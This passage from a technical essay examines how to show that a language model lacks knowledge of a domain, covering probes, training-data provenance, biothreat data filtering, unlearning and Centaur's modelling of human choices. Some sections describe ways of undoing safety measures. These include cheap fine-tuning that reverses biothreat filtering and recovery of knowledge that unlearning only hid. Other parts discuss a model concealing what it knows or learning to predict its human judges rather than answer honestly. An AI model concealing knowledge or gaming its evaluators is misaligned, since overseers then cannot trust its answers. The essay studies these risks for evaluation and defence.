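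*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task hardly resembles language. In that task, each word always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags and guess the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. Selectivity may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify each word.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measured probes by code length instead of accuracy. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the labels by prequential coding, with the probe as the learner and the language model frozen. A probe that has to memorise its answers learns slowly, so the early labels take many bits even if the final accuracy is high. Their results for a probe with two hidden layers, trained on about 950,000 words, were as follows.

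| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, while the code lengths differed by a factor of five. A second kind of code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar lengths at layer 1, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, the code lengths stayed stable but the accuracies varied.

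### Labels that the text gives away

Researchers still use this method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares languages by dividing the code length without a probe by the code length with one. But code length corrects only for memorisation by the probe. If the label is easy to read from the input text, the code length can be short even when the model has contributed nothing.

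Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach, such as counts of short runs of letters or words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose false-belief stories contain the word "leaves" more often than other stories, so word counts alone predict 80% of the labels. If the ceiling is 100%, a probe with 90% accuracy recovers half the 20-point gap between word counts and the ceiling.

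Garg applied this correction to published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate, and every published score was within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents its users.

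Other probes, trained to detect whether comparisons between numbers are true, did better, reaching 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations. A text-only classifier trained on the same comparisons got 49%, about the same as guessing. Testing a probe on a different kind of text from its training examples is therefore a good way to stop wording clues from helping it.

### Usable information

In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase its mutual information with anything else. No layer of a model can therefore contain more information about a character's belief than the story itself, so by this measure there is no reason to probe the model.

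Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the predictors available. Let X be the activations, Y the label, and V a named family of predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor f in V takes x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible label y. Then

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

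is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss when the predictors receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must allow its predictors to ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. It is similar to time-bounded entropy, but restricts which predictors are allowed instead of how long they run.

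Usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose two coin tosses decide where Sally last saw a marble, s, and where it is now, r, with 0 for a basket and 1 for a box. Her belief is false when s and r differ. If a layer stores only s and r, the best linear probe assigns a probability of 50% to a false belief every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. The probe fails because changing s from 0 to 1 moves its weighted sum in the same direction whatever r is, but makes her belief false when r is 0 and true when r is 1. If the next layer computes whether s and r differ, a linear probe can read the answer directly, and the usable information is 1 bit. The Shannon mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

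A probe with a hidden layer could have found that bit in the first layer too. So the claim that a layer contains no information about beliefs is incomplete unless the tester specifies the family of probes.

By naming a family, a tester can establish that the value is low. Xu and colleagues prove that if no prediction is too extreme, an estimate from N examples is within a known margin of the true value with high probability. The margin typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For linear probes, standard training methods also find the best fit to the sample. So with enough stories, a tester could state with 98% confidence that no linear probe gets more than, for example, 0.05 bits from a given layer. Developers need this kind of upper bound on what the model reveals, and Chaitin's theorem rules it out for K(x|M) in nearly all cases. But the bound covers only linear probes, one layer and stories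 of the same kind.

### What a successful false-belief probe shows

Psychologists test whether children understand beliefs with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief is now false will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket. For a probe, the tester can write pairs of stories that differ only in whether Sally sees the move.

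Linear probes have found representations of characters' beliefs since at least 2024, when *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* examined the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which carry information from one position in the text to another. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could read the main character's belief separately from the true state of the world.

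Even so, the signal may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, copied the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from one story into another and measured how the model's answer changed. Some heads in the middle layers responded to whether a character's belief still matched the world. They then tried stories about photographs, such as a picture of a food truck that has since moved, and Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Much the same heads were involved, and the effects across heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

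They also shifted the activations of 22 of these heads in the direction that separates outdated photographs from current ones. This changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the direction from belief stories did. The direction from code had 75% of the effect. Transfer to code was weaker, at 36% for the belief direction.

A successful false-belief probe may therefore have found a general signal that some record is out of date. A system like Hubinger's STEM AI might develop that signal from code alone, without learning anything about people. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A tester could check what the probe found by training a second probe on photograph stories and applying it to belief stories. If the second probe works as well as the original, the original result is weak evidence of psychological knowledge.

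### Information the model does not use

A model may also contain information about beliefs without using it. In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) tested four models that process images and text on a cooperative game in which two agents hold levers that open gates for a third. They gave each model a clip with either a correct statement about what one agent had seen or its opposite. Linear probes distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones with 78% to 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the labels, which rules out memorisation, but the probes might still have used a visual cue, such as the distance between an agent and a gate.

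The models' answers were much less accurate than the probes. InternVL2.5, whose probe reached 93%, correctly answered only 2% of questions about whether an agent had seen an event outside the agent's view. A tester who relied on the model's answers might have concluded that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

Majumdar and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction the belief probe had found. Accuracy on questions about beliefs shifted by 15 percentage points in Qwen2-VL and 33 in Gemma-4. Accuracy on questions about what the agent should do next shifted by 0 and 5 points, respectively. All four models recommended the same cautious action whatever the agent had seen, so their belief representations apparently barely influenced that choice.

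*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap in games with hidden information. Linear probes usually estimated hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. A linear predictor trained on the raw game record was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the models themselves had done much of the inference. Yet the models would have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes recovered.

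Unused information may be harmless if the worry is what the system does now, but under Kumar and Garrabrant's bug argument it counts against the developer as much as information the system uses.

### What a failed probe shows

If a linear probe fails on the Sally stories, the tester has learned that linear probes cannot recover these labels at the layer and position she tried. The choice of probe type, labels, layer or position could have caused the failure.

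The tester may have looked in the wrong place. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found a small part of the activations that holds the colour, and replacing its contents changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. That part did not mark the colour as a belief, and the distinction between belief and reality was in a separate part, at the position where the model reads the question. They also conclude that the model rereads the colour from the text when asked, so a tester who records activations before the question could miss it.

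The labels can also be wrong, even when the property seems obvious. Othello-GPT is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Garg recounts that linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty reached only 74% accuracy, below the 80% available from knowing who had placed each disc. When researchers labelled the squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty", linear probes reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. A model might similarly represent people's beliefs in terms that don't match a psychologist's categories.

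A poor probe can be less accurate than asking the model directly. In one of the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, players infer a secret word from one another's clues. Unlike the cards in their poker game, the words have no natural order, so the researchers replaced their standard linear probe with a comparison between the activations and the model's internal vectors for the candidate words. This method identified the secret word less accurately than asking the model did.

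*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's representations of other people's beliefs change with details of the prompt that should make no difference, while its representations of the true state of the world are fairly stable. A tester should therefore vary the wording of the stories and try every layer, several positions and more than one family of probes.

A failed probe is better evidence of ignorance if the same procedure works on a similar model that can track beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that models with 3 billion weights could not reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen, while models with 7 billion could. A tester could develop the probe on a 7-billion-weight model, then retrain it on the model under test, because the two models' activations have different meanings. If the probe works only on the first model, a badly designed test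 is less likely to explain the failure, although the second model may still store the information in a form the probe can't read.

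## Arguing for ignorance from the training data

Compression tests, fine-tuning and probes all start from the finished model. The people who trained it also know what went into it, and can argue from that instead. If nothing they used contained knowledge of the domain, the model can't have any.

Training is a computation. It takes a body of data D, a training algorithm A and a random seed r, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and turns them into the weights M. Anyone who has D, A and r can repeat the computation, obtain M, and then run the shortest program that rebuilds a domain corpus x from M. The instructions that join these two steps have a fixed length, so

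K(x|D,A,r) ≤ K(x|M) + O(1)

The weights therefore can't make the corpus easier to describe than the training materials already do. Subtracting both sides from K(x) gives the same result in terms of knowledge:

I(x:M) ≤ I(x:D,A,r) + O(1)

Suppose 100,000 choice records follow a law of 3,000 bits, and K(x) is 83,000 bits. If the materials have no bearing on how people choose, K(x|D,A,r) is also 83,000, and conditioning on M can't lower the figure by more than the constant, which shows that M is ignorant of the law. If one document in D states the law, K(x|D,A,r) falls to 80,000. M may or may not have learned the law in training, so the document's presence doesn't show that M knows it.

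The bound holds for any method of searching the weights, including every prompt, every probe and any further training that adds no information about the domain. It also holds if the model deliberately conceals what it knows, because a model can't conceal information that was never in the materials used to train it.

This argument spares the developers from bounding K(x|M) directly, but they must now show that K(x|D,A,r) is large. That is another lower bound on complexity, so Chaitin's theorem applies to it just as it did to K(x|M). The corpus is also much larger than the model: the 550 billion tokens used to train each model in *Deep Ignorance* come to about 18 trillion bits of text at four bytes per token, some 160 times the size of the weights. But people can read text, search it and sometimes date it. If x originated after the developers closed D, the earlier independence bound applies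 with the training materials in place of M.

The argument is also limited because the inequality sets no bound on computing time. An auditor who read the rules and the training program behind AlphaZero would find no opening theory and might conclude that the network would play badly, even though K(x|D,A,r) is tiny when x is a corpus of strong play. With a time limit, the argument works only if the auditor has as much time as training took plus the time allowed for using M. Training can turn information that is hard to extract from D into knowledge ready for use, and an audit that uses less computation than the training run may miss it.

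### Removing a domain from the corpus

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on text about biological threats. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase on higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a second classifier restored about half of the documents flagged in the final phase. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

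The standard benchmark can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its four-way multiple-choice questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also built a set of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this second set. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

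The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat text, over 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. This is still not much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50, and that someone who already had the data could undo the filter for less than $100. Getting the data may be harder, since the documents and benchmark together reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

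Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't change the filtered models' scores on biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text while leaving the knowledge in place. The inequality predicts this difference, because articles on other subjects can restore knowledge that a safeguard has hidden but can't supply what the model never learned.

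The inequality doesn't cover text that a user supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. A claim of ignorance based on the training data therefore applies only to the weights, and we can infer little from it about a model with a search engine.

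O'Brien and colleagues added false versions of the biothreat documents to the last phase of training, expecting this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the text familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess. A systematic distortion of a document still shares many bits with the original, so an auditor can't treat false text about a domain as harmless.

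No filter catches everything, and even a corpus that is 99.9% clean can contain a lot of hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter finds 98% of hazardous documents, and that 44% of what it removes is hazardous. If these rates held throughout the main phase, about 0.08% of the remaining documents would be hazardous. That is about 380 million tokens, more than the 305 million used in the fine-tuning attack. The true amount is probably well below this, because hazardous documents are rarer on the open web than in a test set.

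Results also vary with the filter and the test. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, so the models seem to have kept about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing.

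Filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion weights that aimed to remove medicine and keep the neighbouring domain of biology. Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. These ratios are a fairly intuitive measure of residual knowledge, and they are not zero, since the filtered model still predicts medical text as well as some much smaller model does.

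### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Retraining a large model without a domain's data is expensive, so many developers would rather remove the domain after training. Methods that try to do this are called unlearning. One of them, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on the unwanted text. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on that text towards a random direction.

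These methods can't rely on the provenance argument, because the final weights were produced using the forbidden text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define successful unlearning in terms of mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the mutual information between Y and the final weights is zero. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights would have differed only by chance. Shannon's definition works here because we can easily imagine a single date being different. Filtering meets this standard automatically if no remaining document depends on the answer.

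Deeb and Roger divide a set of unrelated facts into five parts. They unlearn all five, retrain the model on four of them (628 questions), and test it on the fifth (157 questions). Because the facts are unrelated, the model can't learn the fifth part from the other four, so any accuracy it regains must have come from the weights. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the fifth part divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, had learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88% for each of the three unlearning methods they tried. As a control, they retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen, and it got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right.

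More surprisingly, when Deeb and Roger first taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. This weakens the calibration with 20 locked copies, because knowledge from fine-tuning may behave differently from knowledge from pretraining.

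Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method can't test for general laws. A model taught four-fifths of what there is to know about persuasion would learn a good deal about the remaining fifth. The method could also miss facts that are hidden one at a time in separate places in a model. The question doesn't arise for methods that intervene while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that these methods may suppress a model's answers but leave the underlying representation intact.

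### What the cost of relearning measures

Most studies report how much text a model needs before it matches one trained on unfiltered text. Shilov and colleagues used this measure to test a method that keeps a domain in one removable part of the network. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, let articles labelled as biology update only a small set of weights, including one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, and then set those weights to zero. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They removed the fifth of the corpus with the most medical content and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents.

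| | Biology on Wikipedia (Shilov and colleagues) | Medical papers (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 254 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
| Document filtering | 85 to 92 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| The study's own method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

Relearning takes 20 times as long with Glarou and Jaggi's method as with filtering alone, up from 3 times in their smallest model. This is useful to someone releasing weights to the public, but it is poor evidence of ignorance, because the method used the medical documents and the filter didn't. Judging only by the training data, there is a better case that the filtered model is ignorant, even though it relearns faster. Deeb and Roger warned in 2024 that relearning time is misleading when a method is designed to slow fine-tuning.

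The two figures for document filtering differ by a factor of about 900, far too much for model size to explain. The Wikipedia dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so a filtered model needed training on roughly two-thirds as much biology as was available to the unfiltered one. In the medical study, 100,000 tokens were enough, which is about the length of a short book and too little to contain most of medicine.

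The likely reason is the choice of target. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered when its loss on medical papers reaches that of the unfiltered model, which was trained on educational web pages and not specifically on papers. The filtered model is fine-tuned on papers, so it can close the gap partly by learning how they are written. Shilov and colleagues used the same kind of text for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, so their model had less to gain from learning style during fine-tuning.

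Maiwald and colleagues showed how large this effect can be when they fine-tuned a filtered protein model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. The model's average correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. When the unfiltered model received the same fine-tuning, the gap widened again to 0.091. A tester should therefore give both models the same extra training, as Deeb and Roger do, before deciding how much the filtered one has recovered.

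Relearning cost is similar to EDL, but it counts tokens instead of bits, so a page of boilerplate counts as much as a page of new facts. Its advantage is that it translates directly into money and effort. It can also measure how much a model absorbed. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterward. They deliberately left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they zeroed the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The fraction was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

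### Models that stop at a given year

Filtering training data by date is much simpler than filtering it by domain, because no one has to decide what belongs to the domain. Researchers have trained language models only on text written up to a chosen year. Such a model should be ignorant of everything that happened later, so it is a natural test of the provenance argument.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Later text gets into such a corpus in unexpected ways. Scans of old books carry modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, and modern editors add their own notes. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly names the US president in 1936. (A single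 right answer could be an informed guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930.)

Teaching the model to follow instructions risked a second leak, because the example answers usually come from present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers to words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They also trained the tokeniser only on the historical corpus. However, Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which human reviewers checked for later knowledge. Strictly, D should include those questions and any information conveyed by the modern model's choice of them.

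To test the cutoff, the team measured how many bits per byte models needed for descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models with a historical cutoff needed more bits per byte for events after that cutoff, while a modern model's bits per byte stayed comparatively flat.

The most informative case is the failed first attempt in Liu (2026), *Lüshi-1840*, to train a model on Chinese texts composed before 1840, using collections that rarely give dates. Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus mostly ended at 1644 but contained twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model the names of the imperial reigns up to 1840, its most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name, and that reign started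 in 1851.

Liu then rebuilt the corpus as 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters, using a language model to date the books and rules to delete later passages. A search for the names and phrases in those rules found almost nothing, but this showed only that the rules had been applied. A second search, using clues the rules didn't cover, found at least four books probably written after 1840, colophons dated 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. The four late books alone make up 0.05% of the corpus.

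Liu tested the new model, which has 983 million weights, on court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927. The ratio of its bits per character to a modern model's was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820 (95% interval 33% to 44%). Four modern models without a cutoff showed a difference of at most 1%. To check the cause, Liu trained smaller models that differed only in their corpora. Adding the later court records reduced the rise from 33% to 16%. But the rise was gradual and began before 1840, because the main court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820. The test therefore measures which sources a model was trained on and can't establish an exact cutoff year.

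The search of the corpus found text from after 1840, and the model had certainly trained on it, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed it. For contamination on this scale, searching the corpus was more sensitive than testing the model. This is a good reason to ask developers to open their training data even when every test on the model finds no contamination.

Like the independence bound, date limits suit contingent facts. Training data that stops at 1913 has no record of the First World War, but it includes two centuries of novels, sermons and court proceedings about how people behave.

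### Facts that no document states

A corpus can determine a fact without stating it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines whether language models can recover such facts from hints spread over many training documents. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between a code-named city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could sometimes identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

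Picking one city out of 4,000 takes only 12 bits of information. A distance rounded to the nearest 100 kilometres can have about 200 values on Earth, so each statement of distance carries up to 7.6 bits, and three are normally enough to identify the city. A filter that deleted every sentence containing both the code name and "Paris" would remove nothing. This does not contradict the inequality, because K(x|D,A,r) was small all along. It would be a mistake to estimate K(x|D,A,r) from what the documents state instead of what follows from them.

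Fragments can also be enough to teach a skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. The same paper gives indirect evidence about hints in medicine. One version of its filter let the model read medical tokens as context but didn't train it to predict them. Another replaced the tokens with a blank marker. Both versions resisted relearning better than RMU, but in the largest models, relearning medicine took only 3 times as much text as with RMU when the model had been able to read the tokens, compared with 13 times as much when they had been blanked out. The model seems to have learned something about the medical tokens just from reading them as context for other text.

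Maiwald and colleagues found much less of this in proteins. When they withheld some families of viruses, their 650-million-weight model got worse mainly at those families, and it didn't make up the loss from related viruses that remained in the data. How far hints can replace documents probably depends on how tightly the parts of a domain constrain one another. A few distances are enough to identify a city, but little about the proteins of one virus family can be inferred from those of another. Human behaviour is closer to the city example, because many of its regularities show up in almost every account of people.

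### Hiding people from a system in training

Paul Christiano considered applying the idea to people in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). An AI system rewarded for answers that human judges approve may learn to answer honestly, or it may learn to predict what a human would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. Both earn the same reward as long as the judges are right. If developers hid enough information about people and the training process, the judges would be harder to predict, and answering honestly might become the easier policy to learn.

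Christiano concluded that this probably isn't a good approach. Anything people have made would leak some information about them, which the system could reuse to predict its judges. The training signal would leak information too, because every approved answer is an example of human judgement. 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts could reveal up to 10,000 bits about the judges, over three times the length of the 3,000-bit law of choice. Those verdicts are part of D, so a developer has to count them.

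His more general worry was that hiding information from the AI would be security through obscurity, in which a system is safe only while an opponent doesn't know how it works. The opponent would be a learning system that keeps getting better at inference, and the secret would be a fixed set of facts. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people, though he noted that hiding information did defeat his particular arguments for why the problem is hard.

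A comment on the post describes how one might enforce the hiding. During training, developers use a second model to try to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states, and they adjust the first model until the extraction fails. The second model must not already contain the facts, because it could then produce them without extracting them. This is easy to arrange for a password, but for human nature one would have to repeat the whole process in worlds where people were different. Restricting the second model's time and computing power instead would not be enough, because the first model could learn the facts and store them in a form that the second could not decode within those limits.

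### What an outside examiner would need

O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. These statements don't give an examiner enough information to apply the provenance argument. She needs every item in D, A and r, because the inequality fails if the training run had any other input.

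D has to include everything that changed the weights: the pretraining corpus, fine-tuning examples, human ratings, the tasks and scores used in reinforcement learning, and any text that another model wrote. If the developers started from existing weights, she also needs the materials that produced those weights. A description such as "filtered web text" isn't enough. Liu's plan to release a list of all 12,262 books, with the contaminated files marked, comes closer to meeting this standard, because another researcher can then look for clues that Liu missed.

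A is the easiest part to underestimate. It includes the tokeniser, the code, and every setting that somebody chose after looking at results. If developers train 1,000 versions of a model and keep the one that predicts people best, their choice adds up to 10 bits about people. Several hundred such choices could add as much information as the 3,000-bit law. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this selection effect when engineers adjust a system until its designs pass inspection. A log of the experiments would at least let an examiner bound its size. The record of r should cover small differences in the order of arithmetic on parallel hardware, or she cannot reproduce the weights exactly.

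The examiner also needs the documents that the filter removed, both to estimate what it missed and to build tests for the domain. Developers have good reason not to publish these documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered-out data as a precaution. The examiner would therefore probably have to work inside the developer's own systems.

With that access, she could trace the model's knowledge to the training text it came from. *Bergson* (2026), a software library, estimates how much each training token contributed to a result. Its developers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly biothreat text, and ranked the tokens by their estimated effect on the model's biosecurity score. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss on the test questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. The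 same method might find influential passages that a keyword list had missed in a supposedly clean corpus, provided the model had learned enough from them for a test to detect it.

Finally, the examiner has to confirm that these materials produced these weights. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as training the model. Instead, the developer could save the weights at 1,000 points during training, and the examiner could rerun 50 randomly chosen intervals and compare the results with the saved weights. If the developer had used undisclosed text in 60 intervals, she would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If all of the undisclosed text were in one interval, her chance would be 5%, and one interval of a modern training run can hold far more text than a textbook.

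## Human psychology as the test case

Nobody can pick out every training document that bears on human psychology, because almost everything people write shows something about how they think. An examiner who wants to know whether a model is ignorant of the subject must therefore rely mainly on tests of the trained model, and these tests require a domain corpus.

Ordinary dialogue is one possible source of data, but most of its bits encode wording and subject matter. Textbook findings are easy to turn into questions, but a model that can recite them may still predict people badly. Records of persuasion attempts are closest to the feared harm, but each one yields at most about one bit if the outcome is yes or no. They can also mislead, because persuaders choose whom to approach and what to say. Records of choices in experiments cover a narrower range of life, but every scored bit describes something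 a person did in a situation that researchers controlled.

### Centaur in bits per choice

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each participant's session is written out in English, beginning with the instructions they received, followed by what they saw and chose, in order. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between gambling machines whose payouts they have to discover.

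Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on the records of 90% of the participants, and called the result Centaur. Training adjusted only added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's. For comparison, they scored the unmodified Llama and 14 cognitive and statistical models, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses. They fitted the 14 models to the same 90% of participants.

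Centaur's loss was 0.44 nats per choice on the 992,867 choices of the remaining participants, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the cognitive models. The table gives these losses in bits and adds three experiments from outside Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, Psych-101 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
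| Three gambling machines | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.38 | 2.77 | not tested |

Llama's score matters most for a claim of ignorance, because nobody had fine-tuned Llama to predict the choices of participants in experiments. Every choice had at least two options, so uniform guessing takes at least 1 bit per choice. Llama had therefore closed at least 45% of the gap between guessing and Centaur. It also came within 0.03 bits per choice of models psychologists had designed for these tasks.

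Some of this saving doesn't come from what Llama's weights encode about people. The average participant made 178 choices, and Llama could use the earlier ones to predict the next. Suppose someone picks the left-hand machine 70 times out of 100. A simple rule gives each machine a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times the person has picked it and n is the number of choices so far. This rule contains no information about human psychology, yet it encodes the 100 choices in about 91 bits. A model can also predict many choices by working out which machine pays best and assuming that the participant has noticed. Binz and colleagues also used publicly available data, so some of it may have been in Llama's pretraining data.

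One check suggests that Centaur's predictions depend on more than knowledge of sensible play. In four economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial agent whose responses had matching statistics. An examiner could apply the same idea to code length by using a model of a competent player as the reference. The bits saved beyond that reference would be better evidence of knowledge about people in particular.

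Smaller models show more clearly what pretraining contributes. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion weights on Psych-101. They averaged losses over 38 tasks instead of over choices, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. Fine-tuning reduced the loss of the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights from 1.05 to 0.76 bits per choice, and that of the one with 14 billion from 0.93 to 0.73. It improved the larger model less, which is what we should expect if that model had already learned part of what Psych-101 contains from ordinary text. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the larger Qwen3 model without fine-tuning did better than 11 of the 14 fine-tuned models.

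Their results for different amounts of training data also allow a rough estimate of excess description length. Two-thirds of the 14-billion-weight model's improvement came from the first sixteenth of the data. If we encode the training choices in five blocks, using the published losses at each stage, we get about 330,000 bits, or about 2,000 bits per experiment. This figure includes what the model learns about how each experiment works as well as how people behave in it. So a base model that already knows a lot about people may still have a lot to learn about particular experiments.

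### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it learned psychology or a shortcut. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu gave Centaur only a participant's earlier choices, and it kept much of its accuracy in predicting the next ones. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have done so, but Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the past choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four. It did worse under every alteration than with the full text, so it was using some of what they removed.

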